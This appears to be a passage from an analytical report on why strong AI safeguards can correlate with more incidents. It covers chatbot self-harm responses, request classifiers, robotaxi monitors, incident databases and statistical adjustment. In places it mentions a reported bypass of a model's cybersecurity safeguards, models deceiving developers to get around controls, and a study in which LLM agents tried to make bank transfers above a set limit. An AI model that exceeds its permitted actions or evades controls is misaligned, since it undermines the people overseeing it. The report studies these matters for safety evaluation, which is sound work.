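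OpenAI took longer to change how ChatGPT responds to users in distress. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the teenager's family sued the company on 26 August 2025. The same day, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) cited recent cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) previewed changes planned for the next 120 days, including parental controls and a system to route sensitive conversations to reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering). OpenAI updated the default model on 3 October, 38 days after the lawsuit, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). The company said some of this work was already under way, so the lawsuit can't have been the only trigger.

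OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that responses falling short of the company's standards became 65% to 80% less common. Part of the evidence comes from real traffic, where the mix of users could have changed between measurements. Another part comes from a fixed test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which the new model met the standards 91% of the time and its predecessor 77%. This test avoids the thermostat effect because both models were given the same conversations.

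However, the test measures what the model writes, while b concerns what happens to people afterwards. Better answers probably help, but the test doesn't measure how many deaths or injuries they prevent. What counts as a good answer is also somewhat uncertain, because the clinicians who graded responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

Lawsuit counts would be a poor measure of harm. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* mentions that a court has combined a number of ChatGPT mental-health cases into a single proceeding in California. But OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and very few of those conversations could lead to a court case. Suits are also filed well after the conversations they concern. A suit filed after the October update may involve a conversation from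 before it, so an analyst who counted suits by filing date could see an apparent rise in harm after the safeguards improved.

### Targeting within a product

Thresholds and incident responses usually change the safeguards on a whole model or product, while classifiers apply the forecast rule to single requests. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, and may send a flagged request to a weaker model.

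The bias can be very large at this level because requests differ so much in risk. Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 requests out of a million and sends them to a weaker model. Without this protection, 200 of the flagged requests would have led to harm. The weaker model prevents 190 of those cases, leaving 10, or 1 in 1,000 flagged requests. Of the 990,000 other requests, 99 lead to harm, or 1 in 10,000. An analyst comparing the two groups would find a harm rate ten times as high among the protected requests, even though protection had cut their rate by 95%. Comparing requests just above and just below the classifier's threshold would be fairer.

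The analyst may not have the information that prompted the safeguard. OpenAI describes training ChatGPT to use the context of a conversation, because an ordinary-looking request can mean something different after signs of distress. An analyst with a log of single messages could see two identical requests get different responses, without seeing the earlier messages that made one much riskier than the other.

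How often a classifier intervenes is also a poor measure of its strength. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic then changed the classifiers twice within two months, for different reasons.

The first change followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government imposed export controls on 12 June after learning of the report, and Anthropic suspended access to the model for everyone. By 30 June, the company had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic's tests had found that many less capable models could identify the same software flaws. The new classifier may therefore have increased interventions far more than it reduced harm.

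The second change, in August, went in the opposite direction. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier reduced biology-related interventions by about 85% in the company's tests. Interventions fell because the new classifier was better at recognising harmless questions, such as a request to interpret lab results, and not because the risk had fallen. It still generally triggered on dangerous questions. An analyst who used interventions to measure S would see a sharp drop in biology protection in August with no rise in harm, and would wrongly conclude that most of the earlier protection had been useless.

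Other safeguards depend on the user's behavior. Anthropic keeps traffic from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. A developer that restricts accounts on such evidence is responding to incidents and treating each account as a separate deployment. Restricted accounts may still cause more harm than others simply because determined attackers keep trying.

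Protections for minors use age as a rough predictor of risk. If teenagers are more vulnerable than adults, comparing the two groups would make the protections look less effective than they are. Parents choose whether to turn on parental controls, so the direction of the bias there depends on which parents do. The controls will look harmful if parents turn them on because a child is already struggling, but better than they are if the parents who use them are mostly careful ones whose children were at less risk anyway.

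### More mitigation and more harm in McKinsey's survey

A survey by the consultancy McKinsey found an association of the kind these rules would produce. McKinsey (2025) surveyed 1,993 people about the state of AI between 25 June and 29 July 2025, and classed as "AI high performers" those who said their organisations get a relatively high impact from AI. According to Aktagon's *Most Organizations Still Pilot AI While High Performers Scale Through Workflow Redesign* (2025), a summary of the results, high performers protect against more risks than other respondents do. They also report more negative consequences, particularly intellectual property infringement and regulatory compliance problems. Among all respondents, 51% reported at least one negative consequence, and the average organisation was mitigating four AI-related risks, up from two in 2022.

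Sukharevsky, a senior partner at McKinsey, thinks the result is less odd than it looks. He suggests ambitious companies probably use AI for critical work that needs close monitoring, and mitigate the risks more because they know about them. In this report's notation, he is suggesting that high performers have a higher R and respond with a higher S. This is plausible, but the survey doesn't measure R.

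A simpler explanation is that high performers use AI more. According to Aktagon's summary, they have twice as many use cases, and the 51% figure counts organisations with at least one negative consequence, however much they use AI. Suppose an organisation has a 51% chance of at least one negative consequence. If it doubles its uses of AI, and each new use is as likely to go wrong as the old ones and independent of them, the chance rises to 76%. Greater use alone could therefore produce a large gap, even if the uses were no riskier and the mitigation had no effect.

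The comparison also rests on a small group. McKinsey's *AI transformers versus tinkerers* covers 109 high performers and 1,884 others, so a share near one half among the high performers has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Each respondent judged their own organisation's success, precautions and failures, and someone who knows a company's AI work well may report more of all three. The survey also doesn't establish whether the precautions came before the harm or in response to it. It gives no evidence that mitigation causes harm or that it works.

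### Robotaxis with and without safety monitors

Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in the summer of 2025. Electrek's *Tesla's own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* counted nine reported crashes in roughly 500,000 miles from July to November 2025, all with a safety monitor in the car who could intervene. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026), drawing on Electrek's estimates, put the total by January 2026 at 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Waymo's robotaxis, driving with nobody at the wheel, had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024.

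Tesla's cars had 17.5 crashes per million miles and Waymo's had 1.3. Tesla's cars, which have the extra safeguard, seem to crash nearly 14 times as often.

Waymo's figures come from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety of its own study. This ratio is meaningless because the study's researchers had filtered the reports behind Waymo's 64 crashes, while Tesla's 14 were unfiltered. US regulators require companies to report crashes that most human drivers would never mention to the police. Before the rules changed in 2025, companies even had to report a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant records, then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard.

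If the same 22% applied to Tesla, its count would fall to about three and its rate would be roughly three times Waymo's. Three crashes are far too few for a reliable rate, and the right percentage is probably higher, because Tesla's crashes came after its service launched in mid-2025, when the narrower reporting rules were coming in. But Tesla's later reports include a car backing into a pole or tree at 1 mph and a collision with a bus while the Tesla was stationary. Electrek notes that Tesla redacts its crash descriptions, so outsiders can't easily repeat the IIHS procedure.

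The definition of a crash matters just as much when comparing robotaxis with human drivers. Electrek calculated that Tesla's robotaxis crash nine times as often as human drivers if only police-reported human crashes count, and three to four times as often if the human total also includes an estimate of unreported crashes.

The companies also drive in different places. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% below in San Francisco, but 4% above in Austin, where the sample was small. Tesla ran its service only in Austin in these data. A fair comparison would at least use the same city, period, kinds of road and threshold for counting a crash.

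If a careful comparison still found that Tesla's cars crashed more, the thermostat effect would be a natural explanation, because a company has more reason to put a monitor in the car when it trusts its software less. To find b, an analyst would need to know how often Tesla's cars would have crashed with the same software but no monitor. The monitors could be preventing most crashes or very few. The IIHS points out that people who supervise partly automated cars can lose attention and trust the system too much, although it is describing ordinary drivers, not employees whose only job is to watch.

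Comparing supervised and driverless cars within one company would remove some of these differences. Of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes, 25 happened while a person was supervising. But companies don't have to report their mileage, and Waymo volunteers figures only for driverless operation, so the crash rate under supervision can't be calculated. Even with that rate, the comparison could mislead if Waymo uses supervisors mainly when it enters a new city or tries new software.

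## Other explanations for the same correlation and how to tell them apart

The thermostat effect is only one reason why strong safeguards and frequent incidents might go together. A monitor may reveal harm that would otherwise go unnoticed. Users may take more risks because they feel protected. The safeguard may also be useless, or cause harm itself. The right explanation matters because removing a useless safeguard would spare users some refusals without doing harm, but incidents would rise if the safeguard only looked useless.

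### Monitors that find more incidents

Many AI safeguards also collect data. A classifier that blocks a request usually logs it, and a person who monitors an agent writes up what goes wrong. The number of recorded incidents equals exposure times the incident rate (Y) times the share of incidents that somebody records (q). A safeguard that includes monitoring can lower Y and raise q at the same time.

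Suppose a company's AI agents cause 100 harmful events per million sessions, and staff learn of 20% of them and record 20. The company then installs a monitor that prevents 40 of the events and detects 80% of the remaining 60, so staff now record 48. Harm has fallen by 40%, but the recorded rate has more than doubled. Because the monitor raised the detection rate from 20% to 80%, it would have had to prevent more than three quarters of the harmful events for the recorded rate to fall.

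Random assignment would not remove this error. If the company tossed a coin to decide which products got the monitor, S would be unrelated to R and the thermostat effect would disappear, but the company would still record more incidents in the monitored products. To correct the error, it would need a measure of Y that doesn't depend on the monitor.

Public databases add further steps at which incidents can drop out. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, somebody has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and pass it to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report and count it as within scope. Monitoring mostly affects the early steps, while press attention mostly affects the later ones. Automated monitors also miss a good deal. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues,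 2026) cites an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, a figure that excludes incidents nobody noticed.

In a well-known example from hospitals, good practice raised the number of recorded errors. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, studied eight units in two teaching hospitals and expected the better-led ones to make fewer drug errors. Over six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reviewing charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. Recorded error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days and were higher in units where staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly. The rank correlation was 0.74, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Edmondson concluded that staff in well-led units were more willing to report errors.

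The thermostat effect could produce the same result if hospitals gave their best managers the sickest patients. But adjusting for the severity of illness made the association slightly stronger. Harmful drug reactions that involved no error, which should also be more common among sicker patients, showed no relation to leadership.

How the errors came to light also suggests that differences in reporting explain the correlation. Errors known only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with coaching, compared with 0.31 for those that investigators also found in the charts. A chart reviewer can find an error whether or not the nurse feels safe admitting it, so a difference in reporting would produce this pattern. With only eight units, though, the gap could easily be chance. A second researcher provided better support by ranking the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, without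 knowing the error rates or the survey answers. That ranking closely matched the error rates, with one unit out of place. Edmondson still could not separate the errors that staff made from those that came to light, so the study doesn't establish whether the open units made fewer errors.

AI developers could make a similar comparison if they logged the source of each report. A developer that starts encouraging its staff to report mistakes should see more reports from staff, but no matching rise in reports from customers or outside researchers.

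### Separating harm from exposure and reporting

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* has analysts estimate how exposure and harm per unit of exposure changed between two periods, and it labels each combination of changes. The labels include "Escalating", when harm per exposure is rising and exposure isn't falling, and "Mitigating", when exposure is growing and harm per exposure is falling. The paper interprets "Mitigating" as a sign that existing safeguards are working.

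One of its worked examples covers autonomous vehicles in the United States, where the incident rate fell from 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. The number of incidents companies reported to the federal regulator rose from 537 to 1,021, which on its own would suggest a sharp deterioration, but the distance driven rose faster, from about 57 million miles to about 187 million. The calculation gives a 91% probability that the trend is Mitigating.

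Dividing by exposure clearly improves on the raw count, but it doesn't explain why the rate fell. If b is constant, the change in Y equals the change in R minus b times the change in S, and the data provide only the change in Y. The rate would also have fallen if companies had added most of their new miles on easier roads. A change in reporting could also explain the fall, because the regulator narrowed its reporting rules during 2025 and the framework's comparison of two periods cancels out only stable biases. The IIHS study of Waymo's crashes showed that reporting thresholds can matter a great deal. The 2025 mileage is also uncertain because it is an extrapolation that relies heavily on Waymo's announcements.

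The framework's main case study concerns chatbots and self-harm. It asks in how many conversations a chatbot encourages, or fails to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in a US user who is seeking support. The estimates are:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
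| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

These numbers also receive the label Mitigating, though with less confidence: 58.6%, against 31.6% for Unclassifiable and 9.8% for Escalating.

The study's conclusion that safeguards are working comes almost entirely from its inputs. It estimated exposure by multiplying the number of weekly chatbot users by OpenAI's estimate of the share who show signs of suicidal planning. It estimated harm from OpenAI's evaluations of its own models, which imply that about 60% of responses were unsatisfactory until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. It then applied these percentages to every company's chatbots. The estimated share of harmful responses fell because OpenAI had reported better responses. The calculation includes no separate evidence about what happened to users, and it assumes that the proportion of users in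 crisis and the difficulty of their conversations stayed the same.

The incident databases gave a very different impression. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations behind them rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries, one about OpenAI's own statement on how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts and the other about an assessment of harmful chatbot personas. A company that publishes an honest estimate of a problem can therefore add thousands of cases to the record. In the OECD's monitor, matches rose from 8 to 77, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

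The labels also fit successful control poorly. If a developer held its incident rate steady while its risk and user base grew, its trend in harm per exposure would be flat. The definition of Mitigating allows for a flat trend, but the probability calculation counts one as Unclassifiable.

Companies that test autonomous vehicles in California must report collisions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), so DMV records can be used to check databases built from news reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares the DMV's monthly counts with those of the AI Incident Database over 85 months. Their correlation was 0.12. Allowing for delays of up to six months raised it to 0.20 at most, which was not statistically significant.

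The study then sorted the months in each series into six phases, from no known incidents to a persistently high rate. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.062.

Some of that disagreement was unavoidable, because the AI Incident Database had no incidents in 54% of the months. Those months fell into a phase that the DMV series never entered, so agreement could not have exceeded 46%. The two sources also count different things, since newspapers favour dramatic crashes and the DMV receives reports of minor ones. But the weak correlation doesn't depend on how the researchers defined the phases. If news reports track collisions this poorly for one heavily covered technology in one state, an analyst is very unlikely to be able to use them to detect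 a moderate change caused by a safeguard.

The study proposes that panels of experts interpret the data instead of a statistical model. It demonstrates this by using news of Cruise's robotaxis arriving in California in 2022 and leaving in 2023 to find two turning points that also appear in the DMV data. The study acknowledges that this kind of reasoning identifies changes in deployment, not in the underlying risk. Experts can therefore help with exposure, but an analyst would still need another way to estimate R.

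### Attempted and completed harm

Safeguards that block actions create another counting problem, because a blocked attempt may or may not qualify as an incident. Sidhu and colleagues show that definitions differ. The EU AI Act's "serious incidents" require actual harm, while California's SB 53 includes some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is hurt.

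Whether a filter appears to work depends on what the company counts. Suppose users make 100 harmful attempts per million sessions and a new filter blocks 90 of them. If the company counts completed harm, the count falls from 100 to 10. If it counts all attempts, the count stays at 100 and the filter looks useless. If it counts blocked requests and had no way of noticing attempts before it installed the filter, the count rises from 0 to 90 and the filter looks harmful.

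A developer that records both attempts and completed harm can roughly estimate the underlying risk, since the attempts indicate what might have happened without the filter. But attempts can overstate that risk. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave language models access to a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. One version of the bank blocked transfers that broke the rules, and another let them through. On tasks that required arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted violations in 82% of cases when the bank blocked them, but completed violations in only 41% when it did not.

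Yu and colleagues take the gap to show that counting only completed harm can hide a model's persistent attempts to break rules. That is a good reason to log attempts when judging the model. Judging the block, however, requires a comparison with the risk without it, which was 41% on these figures. An analyst who counted every blocked attempt as a prevented violation would credit the block with twice its actual benefit. The study used older open models, so its rates shouldn't be taken as typical of current agents, but the same overcounting could affect any log of blocked requests. False alarms and attackers who repeat the same attempt would inflate the count further.

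### Users who take more risks

Risk compensation occurs when people respond to protection by behaving less carefully. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case for it in a 1975 study of car safety rules. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, summarises Peltzman as claiming that additional deaths among people outside cars offset the effect of regulation on those inside. Robertson contrasts this with several studies which found that seat belts and safer car designs substantially reduced deaths.

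Suppose each unit of safeguard would prevent b incidents if users behaved as before, but leads them to take risks that cause a new ones. Then

Y = R − (b − a)S

If a equals b, the safeguard achieves nothing overall, and if a is larger, incidents increase. A flat or positive correlation can then accurately describe the safeguard's total effect. With the thermostat effect, removing the safeguard would raise incidents by b per unit. With complete risk compensation, removing it would make no difference once users had adjusted, although the period before they did could be dangerous.

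Seat belts allow a fairly direct test because they protect people in cars but not pedestrians or cyclists. If belts make drivers careless, more people outside cars should die. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) uses data on belt use and traffic deaths in the US states from 1983 to 1997. It first compares states, adjusting for differences such as income and traffic density. In this comparison, 10% higher belt use went with about 1.1% more deaths per mile among people in cars, which, taken at face value, suggests that belts increase deaths.

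When Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time, the sign reversed, and 10% more belt use went with about 0.5% fewer deaths. When they used only the changes in belt use associated with new seat belt laws, the reduction was about 1.3%. Their explanation for the original correlation is that people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. In this report's terms, each driver is a controller who sets S according to R.

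Some earlier researchers had found the same positive correlation and taken it as evidence of risk compensation. Cohen and Einav think those researchers probably erred by ignoring why people wear belts. In Cohen and Einav's own analysis, belt use had no statistically significant effect on deaths among people outside cars. They estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save about 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the government's estimate of 5,536. Some compensation that endangers mainly the people in the car could explain the difference, but the government's estimate could also have been too high.

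Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced the effects of the laws and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among people in cars by 5% to 9%. Most of their estimates show no increase in deaths among people outside cars. But when they gave more populous states more weight, deaths outside cars rose in three of four analyses after states moved to this stricter enforcement. The evidence against risk compensation is therefore strong but not conclusive.

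Other tests disagree about how much drivers compensate for safer cars. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some compensation, but much less than the benefit of the safety devices. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or none. Racing drivers seem to compensate more. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. This is about what one would expect, since racing drivers know exactly how safe their cars are and win prizes for using the extra safety margin.

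Most chatbot users can't adjust to a hidden classifier because they don't know about it, so it should produce little compensation. A programmer who knows that an AI agent runs in an isolated environment is more likely to compensate, for instance by approving its actions without reading them. Checking for harm that the isolation doesn't prevent, such as bugs in the code the agent writes, would be the equivalent of looking at pedestrian deaths.

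Developers are more like the racing drivers, because they know their safeguards well and gain from releasing more capable models. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model, so better safeguards let it release models it would otherwise hold back. A comparison of safeguards on a single model would miss this compensation, because the additional risk comes with the next model.

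### Safeguards that do nothing or cause harm

A safeguard might have no effect because it blocks information that people can easily get elsewhere, or because it never reaches the people who cause the harm. It might increase harm if refusals send users to a less protected product, or if a new monitor produces so many false alarms that reviewers overlook the real ones. In either case, a developer that puts the safeguard where risk is high will see a positive correlation between S and Y, just as it could with a safeguard that works.

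The deepfake case study in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* provides some evidence of failure. The researchers adjusted the monthly number of deepfake incidents for public attention and for exposure, which they estimated from the popularity of deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub. The resulting measure of risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok introduced a policy in August 2020, but it rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The study reports "null or perverse effects" for broader measures taken in 2022–2024, such as the EU AI Act and the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety. It argues that a platform can control what appears on its own service, while governments have no comparable way to reach anonymous users of freely available software.

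That explanation is reasonable, but the timing makes the comparison unfair. Governments acted when deepfakes were already spreading, so their measures would look useless or harmful even if they had slowed the growth. TikTok acted when recorded deepfake incidents were close to zero, so its apparent success is based on very few cases. One platform's policy also probably couldn't account for such a large fall in a count covering the whole internet. This evidence can't show whether the policies were ineffective or only looked that way because of the thermostat effect.

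A measure of the underlying risk would help to do so. In the example of the companion app and the writing assistant, the risks were 100 and 20 incidents per million sessions, a gap of 80. With strengths of 6 and 1, the gap in actual incidents depends on b as follows:

| True b | Incidents, companion app | Incidents, writing assistant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (prevents harm) | 40 | 10 | 30 |
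| 0 (no effect) | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| −5 (causes harm) | 130 | 25 | 105 |

When the riskier product has the stronger safeguard, incidents vary less than risk if the safeguard works, unless the company overshoots badly. They vary as much as risk if the safeguard is useless, and more if it is harmful. The slope of Y on S is positive in all three cases, so the analyst has to compare the variation in incidents with the variation in risk to tell them apart.

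### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

Critics say Rowe's driving parable begs the question, because the simplest model of a steady speed is a constant, with no role for the pedal. They add that if earlier data had established that the pedal works, those data would be enough without the thermostat argument.

A flat incident record can't show that a safeguard works. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that a classifier prevents harm. Incidents would stay flat if the classifier worked and the developer controlled it well, but also if it did nothing and the risk happened to be steady. If a flat record is equally likely in both cases, seeing it should leave the analyst's estimate at 60%. A company that cites its steady incident rate as proof that its safeguards work makes the same error as a critic who cites the missing correlation as proof that they're useless.

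Evidence about the disturbance can tell these explanations apart. Rowe's passenger could see the hills. A car with a disconnected pedal would slow down on the way up, so a constant speed on a hilly road means that something is offsetting the slope, though it may not be the pedal. Similarly, in an AI company, a safeguard other than the one under study may be offsetting the risk. But if the strength of one safeguard rises and falls with the risk while the others stay the same, that safeguard is the leading candidate.

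The argument is also useful when there is earlier evidence. A developer may know from tests before launch that a classifier blocks most attacks of a certain kind, and then find no correlation between the classifier's strength and incidents after launch. The thermostat effect explains why the missing correlation doesn't refute the test results. Friedman used the idea in roughly this way, to explain why a long-standing correlation had disappeared.

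### Tests that separate the explanations

Kennaway's test for control, the Test for the Controlled Variable, can also help separate a safeguard that works from one that does nothing. Suppose outside researchers have shown that a new jailbreak works. If the developer is controlling incidents with an effective safeguard, S should rise and incidents should stay near their usual level or soon return to it. If the safeguard does nothing, the developer may still tighten it, but incidents will remain high as long as attackers use the jailbreak. The size of the disturbance has to be measured from a source other than the incident log, since a change in monitoring could also make the number of logged incidents jump.

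Severe incidents can help show whether the correlation comes from better detection. A death or a major data theft will probably come to light with or without a monitor, but a minor rule violation may go unnoticed without one. If closely monitored products have more minor incidents than other products, but their number of severe incidents is no higher, better detection is a likely reason.

But risk compensation can produce a similar pattern. Cohen and Einav cite a study of one seat belt law after which accidents became more common but deaths per accident fell. To tell the two explanations apart, an analyst could check whether users knew about the safeguard and whether they changed their behaviour after it arrived. The comparison also needs enough severe incidents to reveal a pattern, and many AI products have too few.

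The table shows what we would expect to see if only one explanation applied. In real data, several may apply at once. For example, a monitor may prevent harm, record more of the harm that remains, and be used first on the riskiest products.

| Explanation | Does S track R? | Do incidents vary less than risk? | What follows a known rise in risk? | Do severe, hard-to-miss incidents show the same pattern as minor ones? |
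|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat effect | Yes | Yes | S rises, and incidents stay near their usual level or return to it | Yes, if the controller responds to both |
| Detection and reporting | Not necessarily | Recorded incidents can't settle this | Recorded incidents rise most where monitoring is strongest | No, the excess is mostly in minor incidents |
| Risk compensation | Not necessarily, but users take more risks after S rises | Hardly, if users offset most of the protection | Incidents rise, and tightening S brings little lasting relief | Often not, because accidents can become more common but less severe |
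| Safeguard does nothing | Yes if the correlation is positive, no if it is flat | No, they vary about as much | Incidents rise with the risk, whatever happens to S | Yes |
| Safeguard causes harm | Not necessarily | No, and they vary more if S tracks R | Tightening S adds to the rise | Depends on the kind of harm it causes |

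## Adjusting for the risk that prompted the safeguard

An analyst who can measure the underlying risk can get around the thermostat effect by comparing only products that faced the same risk. Statisticians call this adjustment. It is probably the most common identification strategy (a research design, and its assumptions, that separates a safeguard's effect from the reasons for deploying it).

Suppose a company has 200 products and puts a monitor on most of the risky ones and a few of the others. The monitor prevents 15 incidents per million sessions on each product that has it.

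| Underlying risk | Products with the monitor | Incidents in each | Products without it | Incidents in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 85 | 20 | 100 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 80 | 20 |

The monitored products average 69 incidents and the unmonitored ones 36, so the monitor seems to add 33. Analysts usually correct for risk by matching, regression or weighting. Matching pairs each monitored product with an unmonitored one at the same risk, and the difference is −15 in every pair. Regression fits one equation to all 200 products, with separate terms for risk and the monitor, and also gives −15. Weighting keeps every product but counts some more heavily. A low-risk product had a 20% chance of getting a monitor, so each of the 20 that got one counts five times, while each of the 80 monitored high-risk products counts 1.25 times. After the same correction to the unmonitored products, the average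 is 45 incidents with the monitor and 60 without it.

An analyst who knew R exactly, in incidents per million sessions, could calculate b = (R − Y)/S from a single product, without comparing products. In practice, risk is usually measured as a score, such as a rating from 1 to 5 or the share of test attacks that succeed. The analyst then has to use the same data to estimate both b and how the score translates into incidents.

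### Why the controller has to make mistakes

The householder in *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference*, who sets the heating or cooling each morning from the outdoor temperature, shows where the information comes from. In that model

indoor temperature = outdoor temperature − cooling + fluctuations

cooling = outdoor temperature − target + slips

with negative cooling standing for heating. The first line is Y = R − bS with b = 1, plus some noise. Putting the second line into the first gives an indoor temperature equal to the target, plus the fluctuations, minus the slips. The weather has vanished from the indoor record.

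Suppose the outdoor temperature has a standard deviation of 5 degrees and the householder's slips have a standard deviation of half a degree. A regression of indoor temperature on cooling alone gives a slope of about −0.01, so cooling seems to have a hundredth of its real effect. A regression on both cooling and outdoor temperature gives the correct coefficients, −1 for cooling and +1 for outdoor temperature. It predicts cooling from outdoor temperature and estimates the effect of cooling from the prediction errors, which are the slips. When the householder cools the house half a degree too much, the house is half a degree too cold. For a developer that follows a forecast, where S = kR + u, the regression removes kR and estimates b from the independent variation u.

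A perfect controller makes no slips, so the safeguard's effect can't be estimated, as Rowe argued about the pedal and the slope. If S is always exactly 0.0625R and b is 10, then Y = R − 10S, but Y = 0.375R fits the same records equally well. In the second equation, the safeguard has no effect and each point of risk adds 0.375 incidents instead of 1.

Near-perfect control makes the effect of cooling almost as hard to estimate as perfect control does. If the fluctuations also have a standard deviation of half a degree, 100 days of records give the effect with a standard error of about 0.1. If the householder's slips were a tenth as large, the same precision would take 10,000 days of records, or about 27 years.

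The adjustment also has to roughly match the shape of the relationship between the variable being adjusted for and the outcome. In a classroom simulation in *Bias remaining after adjusting for pre-treatment variables* (2024), an accelerated programme goes mostly to students with high scores on an earlier test. The programme's true effect is 0.5. The estimated effect is 0.60 without adjusting for the earlier test and 0.50 after adjusting for it. The teacher then tried to show the class that a straight-line adjustment fails when the true relationship is curved, but found this surprisingly hard. Three different curves produced no detectable bias, and a much steeper one moved the estimate only to 0.475.

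Straight-line adjustment is likely to work less well for AI safeguards than it did in the simulation. There, a student's chance of entering the programme rose almost in a straight line with the earlier score, and the adjustment goes wrong only if both the assignment rule and the risk are curved. With a capability threshold, the chance of getting a safeguard jumps at a particular score. Suppose models' scores on a hazard test are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the underlying risk in incidents per million sessions is 100 times the square of the score, and a company adds a classifier to every model above 0.8. A straight line fits the steep end of that curve badly, so a classifier with no effect would show up in the regression as adding about 19 incidents per million sessions. A classifier that prevented 19 would look useless. Matching would at least expose the problem, because the analyst would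 find no unprotected models above 0.8 to compare with the protected ones.

### When some of the risk goes unmeasured

Adjustment can fail badly even with a very good measure of risk. In Kennaway's simulated control system, the controlled variable is exactly the sum of the action and the disturbance, so an observer who measured both could add them and get a correlation of 1 with it. When Kennaway split the disturbance into two unrelated parts and let the observer see only the larger one, which had 90% of the variance, the correlation fell to 0.132.

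The correlation collapsed because the controller worked well. It had reduced the standard deviation of the controlled variable to 0.046, while the unseen part of the disturbance had a standard deviation of 0.318, about seven times as large. The error in the observer's explanation was therefore far larger than the variation it was meant to explain. Kennaway notes that better control makes the correlation even smaller.

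The same thing happens to an estimate of b when a developer's safeguards follow the whole underlying risk but the analyst can adjust for only part of it. The slope formula for a forecast-following developer still applies, with the variance of the unmeasured risk in place of σ². The table uses the earlier values (b = 10, k = 0.0625 and a standard deviation of 40 in the underlying risk), and the true slope is −10 throughout.

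| Standard deviation of the independent variation (τ) | No adjustment | 90% of the risk's variance measured | 99% measured | All measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +6 | +6 | +6 | No estimate |
| 0.3 | +5.8 | +4.0 | −3.4 | −10 |
| 1 | +3.8 | −3.8 | −9.1 | −10 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −7.8 | −9.8 | −10 |

If a developer's safeguards only loosely follow the risk, as in the bottom row, an analyst can estimate their effect fairly well by adjusting for a decent risk score. The safeguards still look harmful after the same adjustment if they follow the risk closely. Readers therefore learn little from a report that an analyst "controlled for risk" unless they also know how much S varied among products with the same score.

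The unmeasured part of the risk causes bias only if the safeguards respond to it, so the analyst needs to know only what the controller acted on.

### Measuring what the controller knew

*Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* leaves readers to work out what happens if the householder can only go by yesterday's temperature. In that case, an analyst can adjust for either day's temperature. Today's weather affects the house directly, but it is related to the cooling only through yesterday's temperature, so adjusting for yesterday's temperature is enough to remove the bias.

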